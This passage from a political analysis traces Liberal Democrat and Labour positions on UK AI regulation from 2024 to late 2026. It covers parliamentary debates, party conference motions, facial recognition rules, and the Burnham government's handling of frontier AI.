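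This approach depends on regulators having the money and legal powers to act. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, told Narayan she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and doubted that the existing rules would deal with it. Narayan offered to look at any gap she could identify. Holmes reported that the budget of the equality regulator, which would have to bring many such cases, had been frozen for more than a decade. That regulator and those for data protection and online safety had told a parliamentary committee that technology was changing faster than regulation could.

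A more basic problem is that ministers said "most" AI, or "the vast majority" of it, should be regulated at the point of use, but Labour's promise was about the rest. If a developer trains a model that can help people break into computer networks, waiting until someone uses it may be too late. Clement-Jones raised this with Lord Leong on 8 January 2026, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), and asked whether the government was not "giving a free pass to general AI developers".

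Leong answered that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" That is a fair question about a general AI law, but Labour had already answered it for its own bill by choosing to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Leong also said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. This testing was useful, but it still depended on the companies' cooperation.

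By Holmes's account, there had still been no consultation in the spring of 2026. Vallance's warning against haste does not explain this, because consultation lets a government find the mistakes in a proposal before it legislates. The warning does deserve some weight as a reason to delay the law itself. He said AI was changing "day by day", and a law written around the models of 2024 might have aged badly.

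The other argument for waiting was based on the EU's experience. In the November exchange Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer who advises small AI companies, said the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI companies there, and that complying with its rules for a high-risk system could cost a company up to €500,000 a year. Lloyd called this "an extremely good point". Ranger did not name the analysis behind his figures. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so the cost must have been a forecast, and many other things affect the number of new companies.

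Even if Ranger's figures were right, they would be a weak argument against Labour's bill, which would have applied to a few very large developers and no start-ups. They are a stronger argument against the Liberal Democrats' cross-sectoral framework, which would also have covered small companies. The party's MPs and peers did not have to answer that objection while they were asking about Labour's bill.

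### Whose manifesto

No Liberal Democrat cited *For a Fair Deal* in any of the six interventions. Web searches turn up no other speech in which one of the party's MPs or peers cited it on AI, although a full search of Hansard might find one. Olney, Clement-Jones and Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman in the Westminster Hall debate, all quoted Labour's manifesto. Spencer said the government's uncertainty was damaging business confidence. Collins's digital Bill of Rights was one of the Liberal Democrats' 2024 pledges, but she introduced it only as "the Lib Dems' call".

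In March 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Gibson tabled a motion on AI and the creative industries that repeated the manifesto's central promise on AI almost word for word, without naming the manifesto (UK Parliament, 2026). It urged the government to ensure that "forthcoming AI legislation" set up a "clear, workable and well-resourced cross-sector regulatory framework". Fourteen of the 22 MPs who signed were Liberal Democrats, including Wrigley, despite his doubts in December. Motions like this let MPs record an opinion and are rarely debated. Most of the text was about copyright, and by then there was little sign of any AI legislation that could set up the framework.

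Quoting Labour made sense. A minister can dismiss the manifesto of a party that won 72 seats by saying that voters chose a different one, but has to explain why the government has not kept its own promise. The argument also appealed to people who did not share Liberal Democrat policy, including Conservatives and Labour backbenchers who wanted the bill. It carries particular weight in the Lords, where by convention peers do not block a bill promised in the governing party's manifesto. It also meant that the Liberal Democrats did not have to defend their own text, which named no regulator and no powers.

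The drawback was that the party spent much of its limited time asking for a much narrower law than the one it wanted. Even if Labour had kept its promise in full, the law would have covered only a few frontier developers and left the rules for the rest of the economy unchanged.

Appealing to Labour's manifesto could also be awkward for the Liberal Democrats, who wanted Labour to break other parts of it. On 14 May 2026, the day after the King's Speech, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Fox noted that AI would affect every part of the economy and that there was still no AI bill. "How can that be sensible?" he asked. Later in the same speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026), he urged Labour to abandon its manifesto's limits on closer ties with Europe. He said the world had changed since 2024 and that sticking to "an out-of-date manifesto" was "a dereliction of leadership",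 an argument ministers could also have used about their AI pledge.

Neither Fox nor the Liberal Democrat peer who repeated his question on 19 May relied on that pledge. The peer, whose speech is quoted in Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026), called the absence of a bill "inexplicable", said that fragmented rules would not be adequate for more advanced AI, and asked for "binding comprehensive regulation". That request was much closer to what the Liberal Democrats had promised in 2024 than anything in Labour's manifesto was.

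## A new party paper and a new prime minister, May to December 2026

On 20 May 2026, a week after the King's Speech, Victoria Collins told the Commons that she and her counterpart in the Lords had published a "comprehensive paper" on how Britain could thrive in the age of AI. She asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan replied that the government had "a very clear strategy" and had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, but according to Parallel Parliament, he did not mention a bill.

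### What the paper proposed

The paper was almost certainly *A Liberal Vision for AI*, by Collins and Lord Clement-Jones. Their online form for requesting a copy, *Sign Up*, calls it a "Spokesperson paper", meaning that it gave their own views and party members had not voted on it. They had consulted more than 100 interested parties, including Anthropic, Google, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. They had also run a policy hub called Everyday AI for a year. The Social Liberal Forum's *Getting the Tech Revolution Right* records that Collins previewed the hub's work at a lunch that spring and warned that older people and women from ethnic minorities were less likely to be using AI.

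The party announced the main proposals on 22 April in *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* (2026), which led with Britain's reliance on American technology. The government had nearly £8 billion of active contracts with large American companies, and the party feared a "Trump shut off" of essential services. It wanted public bodies to buy more from British firms. The £8 billion is a poor measure of dependence on American AI, because about £5.2 billion of it is with Accenture and DXC, which mostly build and run computer systems for clients. Microsoft and Google have only £70 million between them. The party had better evidence in a government survey, in which every central government organisation that replied used one of two American cloud providers.

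The proposal closest to the manifesto was for a "single, powerful AI regulator" to enforce a legally binding code of ethics. Testing for safety and bias would become compulsory. In spring 2024 the party had asked its members whether to have one regulator or give new duties to many, a question that the manifesto left open and this proposal settled. The announcement does not mention penalties or a budget, or explain how the new body would share work with existing regulators. A bank that used AI to assess loans might have to answer to the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner and the AI regulator for the same system.

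The party had moved from the "modern and flexible" copyright rules of its 2024 manifesto to an opt-in system, in which AI companies would need the consent of writers, artists and musicians and would have to pay them. Other new proposals included a legal right for people to control the use of their likeness in deepfakes, a national agency for online crime, and an AI GCSE (an exam normally taken at 16).

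The announcement does not mention frontier models. Compulsory safety testing could apply to them, but the party did not say which systems it had in mind, who would run the tests or whether the regulator could block a release. In the earlier example, the company whose new model could help an amateur break into computer networks would probably have had to test for this, but might still have been free to release the model afterwards.

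### What the party's conference adopted

Liberal Democrat members vote on policy at conferences each spring and autumn. In spring 2025 they endorsed the long policy paper that had not been ready for the manifesto. The party's motion called for AI regulation that would draw on the example of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, with powers to monitor, inspect, audit and enforce. The authority licenses embryo research and fertility clinics, which cannot lawfully offer IVF without its permission. Similar licensing would be a very strong form of control over AI, but the motion does not include a licence requirement for developers.

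Members also voted to expand people's rights over automated decisions and to make AI developers keep records of the data they used, which independent auditors would check. The party had accidentally left most of these clauses off the printed agenda. One clause repeated the manifesto's promise to apply to join the Trade and Technology Council, which was dormant by then.

The Liberal Democrats passed the second motion, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which Collins moved, in autumn 2026. It notes that 71% of British businesses see unclear rules as a barrier to adopting AI, and that 57% of the banking sector sees regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to investment. Those figures support the case for the framework that the party promised in 2024, but the motion does not call for a framework, an AI bill or a regulator, even though Collins had proposed a single regulator only that April. Most of it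 concerns finance for start-ups, public contracts, skills and data centres. The 2025 policy presumably still stands, since nothing in the new motion cancels it.

The motion covers frontier AI because of an amendment moved by Clement-Jones. The first draft would have had the AI Security Institute take up "ethical considerations", so that AI systems used data responsibly and did not entrench inequality. His amendment called on the government to widen the institute's scope to frontier systems that posed a material risk to national security, or a material risk of catastrophe or of significant harm to individuals or groups. Neither the manifesto nor the 2025 motion had singled out frontier AI in this way.

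The institute was already testing frontier models, so the change mainly added harm to individuals and groups, including violations of their rights. The motion would not give the institute the power to make a developer hand over a model, a power Sarah Olney had asked for a year earlier. The party also dropped an explicit line about inequality, a subject much closer to its manifesto.

| Pledge in 2024 | Party policy since then |
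|---|---|
| Cross-sectoral framework for AI | Inspection and enforcement powers (spring 2025); single regulator (April 2026 proposals); absent from the autumn 2026 motion |
| Entry to the Trade and Technology Council | Repeated in spring 2025; absent in 2026 |
| Common international standards | An international agreement on AI (2025); "enforceable multilateral standards" (autumn 2026) |
| Halt to live facial recognition | Not mentioned; the 2025 motion asks for safeguards against bias in criminal justice AI |
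| Legal framework for biometric surveillance | Not mentioned |
| Digital Bill of Rights | Stronger "digital rights of every citizen" (2025), without the bill |
| Citizens' assemblies on the state's use of AI | Not mentioned |
| Treaties on technology in warfare | Not mentioned |

The table covers the two conference motions and the proposals the party announced in April. The party has not necessarily abandoned a pledge that none of them repeats. The international pledge became firmer in the autumn motion, in which members wanted Britain to build on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that Britain signed in 2024. The convention was a more realistic starting point than the dormant EU-US Trade and Technology Council, although it leaves each country a good deal of choice about how to apply it to private companies.

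### The Lords in June and July

On 4 June Lord Holmes asked the government how it assessed the case for a cross-sector AI bill, and peers debated this for an hour. Hansard (2026) records speeches from two Liberal Democrats. Lord McNally wanted a committee of MPs and peers from all parties to take evidence on a bill before Parliament debated it, like the one he had sat on for the Communications Act 2003. An AI bill committee could not start until ministers had proposals for it to examine. He also suggested an AI equivalent of COBRA, the committee in which ministers and officials handle emergencies, to look ahead for problems.

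Clement-Jones called the missing bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". He said the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He asked why ministers, who had the mandate and "their own manifesto", would not bring forward "the cross-sector framework" that the House, the public and experts wanted.

This conflated two parties' promises. Labour had a mandate for binding rules on a handful of companies, while the cross-sectoral framework came from the Liberal Democrats' manifesto, which he did not mention. He had finally asked for his party's policy by name, but he justified it with Labour's promise. He also overstated how much the speakers agreed. Lord Harper, a Conservative, supported a short law that would make existing regulators follow common principles, but opposed a single regulator. Lord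 Young of Acton, another Conservative, opposed a cross-sector regulator because large companies could afford compliance departments and "scrappy upstarts" could not. Neither Liberal Democrat answered him or mentioned that their party had proposed a single regulator six weeks earlier.

Clement-Jones most sharply criticised the sandboxes in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which are controlled trials with some rules relaxed. The government's briefing notes said that a successful trial could lead to a law being permanently removed. He feared a "Henry VIII power grab", in which ministers would change Acts of Parliament by order, without a new Act. His party also wanted sandboxes, run with local councils, but its proposals do not mention suspending any laws.

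Several speakers were thinking of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had given a preview version to selected partners but not to the public. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said that the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. Young thought Anthropic's decision to withhold the model proved that companies had a commercial reason to take safety seriously. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, drew the opposite lesson, since the next company might be "more blindly profit-driven" and release such a model anyway. Watson's argument is better, because a law on frontier AI is needed mainly for companies that would not take such precautions voluntarily. Tarassenko wanted to establish the institute in law so that a future government could not quietly close it, which went beyond what the Liberal Democrats'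 conference asked for that autumn.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, repeated that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use. In January ministers had written to 19 regulators asking how each would enable safe innovation with AI. She said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after the institute's tests, which is evidence that voluntary testing can work. But she gave no date for a consultation, though a Labour colleague, Baroness Alexander, had asked for one. When Holmes asked what happened in a field with no competent regulator, Lloyd answered that regulation had to balance consistency against context, which did not address that gap.

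Clement-Jones tried again on 16 July. The transcript on Westminster Brief does not name the speakers, but one declared his interest as an adviser to DLA Piper on AI. He asked whether the government, having followed Australia in restricting social media for under-16s, would also follow its plan for mandatory AI standards. The minister talked about investment, training for 10 million workers and "a context-specific regulatory approach", but did not mention Australia. Another peer asked whether the new prime minister knew of this approach and supported it, and the minister did not answer that either.

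### Facial recognition

The King's Speech in May had moved the government closer to one of the manifesto's pledges and further from another. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, set out when their use was justified, and establish one independent body to oversee them and give advice.

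The bill would supply a good part of the biometric framework that the Liberal Democrats had promised and respond to the Court of Appeal's complaint about officers' discretion. But it would allow police to keep scanning faces under set rules, while the party had promised an immediate halt to live facial recognition. This would defeat the pledge if the party meant a lasting ban. If it meant only a pause until Parliament had legislated, the bill could come close to fulfilling the pledge, although police would have kept using the technology in the meantime.

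The party's proposed halt to facial recognition would also have covered private companies, such as shops that scan customers for suspected thieves. A bill about policing may not cover them. Members could have responded at the autumn conference, but their AI motion does not mention facial recognition.

### Burnham's government

Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June, and Andy Burnham succeeded him. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described Burnham as perhaps less vocal on technology than Starmer. The new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI policy, and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Liberal Democrats' autumn motion also proposed bringing AI into a department with an economic purpose, which it called a Department for Growth.

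On 18 September the Guardian reported that work on compulsory testing of models before release had lapsed. Such testing would have been the core of the frontier AI bill. Three weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

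In October ministers instead tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create powers over AI companies. The bill is meant to protect essential services from attack and disruption. In June Lloyd had told peers that the bill was deliberately written without specifying the risks of particular technologies, so that it would not go out of date. A clause about one industry departs from that principle. It may give ministers some of the authority over developers that Labour promised. But a cyber security law is unlikely to help a benefit claimant or job applicant whom software has treated unfairly, and the Liberal Democrats' framework was largely meant to protect such people.

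The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It lists ten gaps in British regulation, including that the government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one, and that companies do not have to report incidents. Two of the committee's eleven MPs, Charlie Maynard and Joshua Reynolds, are Liberal Democrats. Against that list, their party's autumn motion would have changed little, because a wider scope for the AI Security Institute would not fill any of these three gaps.

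Burnham appeared before senior MPs on 30 November, where Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked him about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that there was evidence that AI was speeding up the development of new models, and that nobody knew whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations". Burnham told the MPs that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week.

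*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, summarises Burnham's answer as a call for countries to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027. The proposed deal resembled the AI agreement that Liberal Democrat members had voted for in 2025 and, like the inspection agency Collins had proposed, would need American consent. One news search found no Liberal Democrat reply to Burnham, but it could easily have missed one.

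On 6 December Labour's Jonathan Reynolds argued that Britain could lose its access to frontier models if it legislated. The institute's early access to Mythos is one example of what could be lost, because Anthropic granted it voluntarily. Collins had dismissed a similar threat during the copyright debate in May 2025.

Lord Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, supplied some evidence for her view in the debate on 4 June. The competition regulator was imposing binding rules on Google's search business, and Google had stayed in Britain and promised publishers more control over the use of their work. But Google earns a great deal from British search advertising, whereas a company with a new model could simply launch it in Britain a few months late. Collins's own party had also become less confident about American technology by April 2026, when it warned that Trump might shut it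 off. As a remedy, the Liberal Democrats wanted Britain to buy and build more of its own technology, whereas Reynolds wanted it to be wary of legislating.
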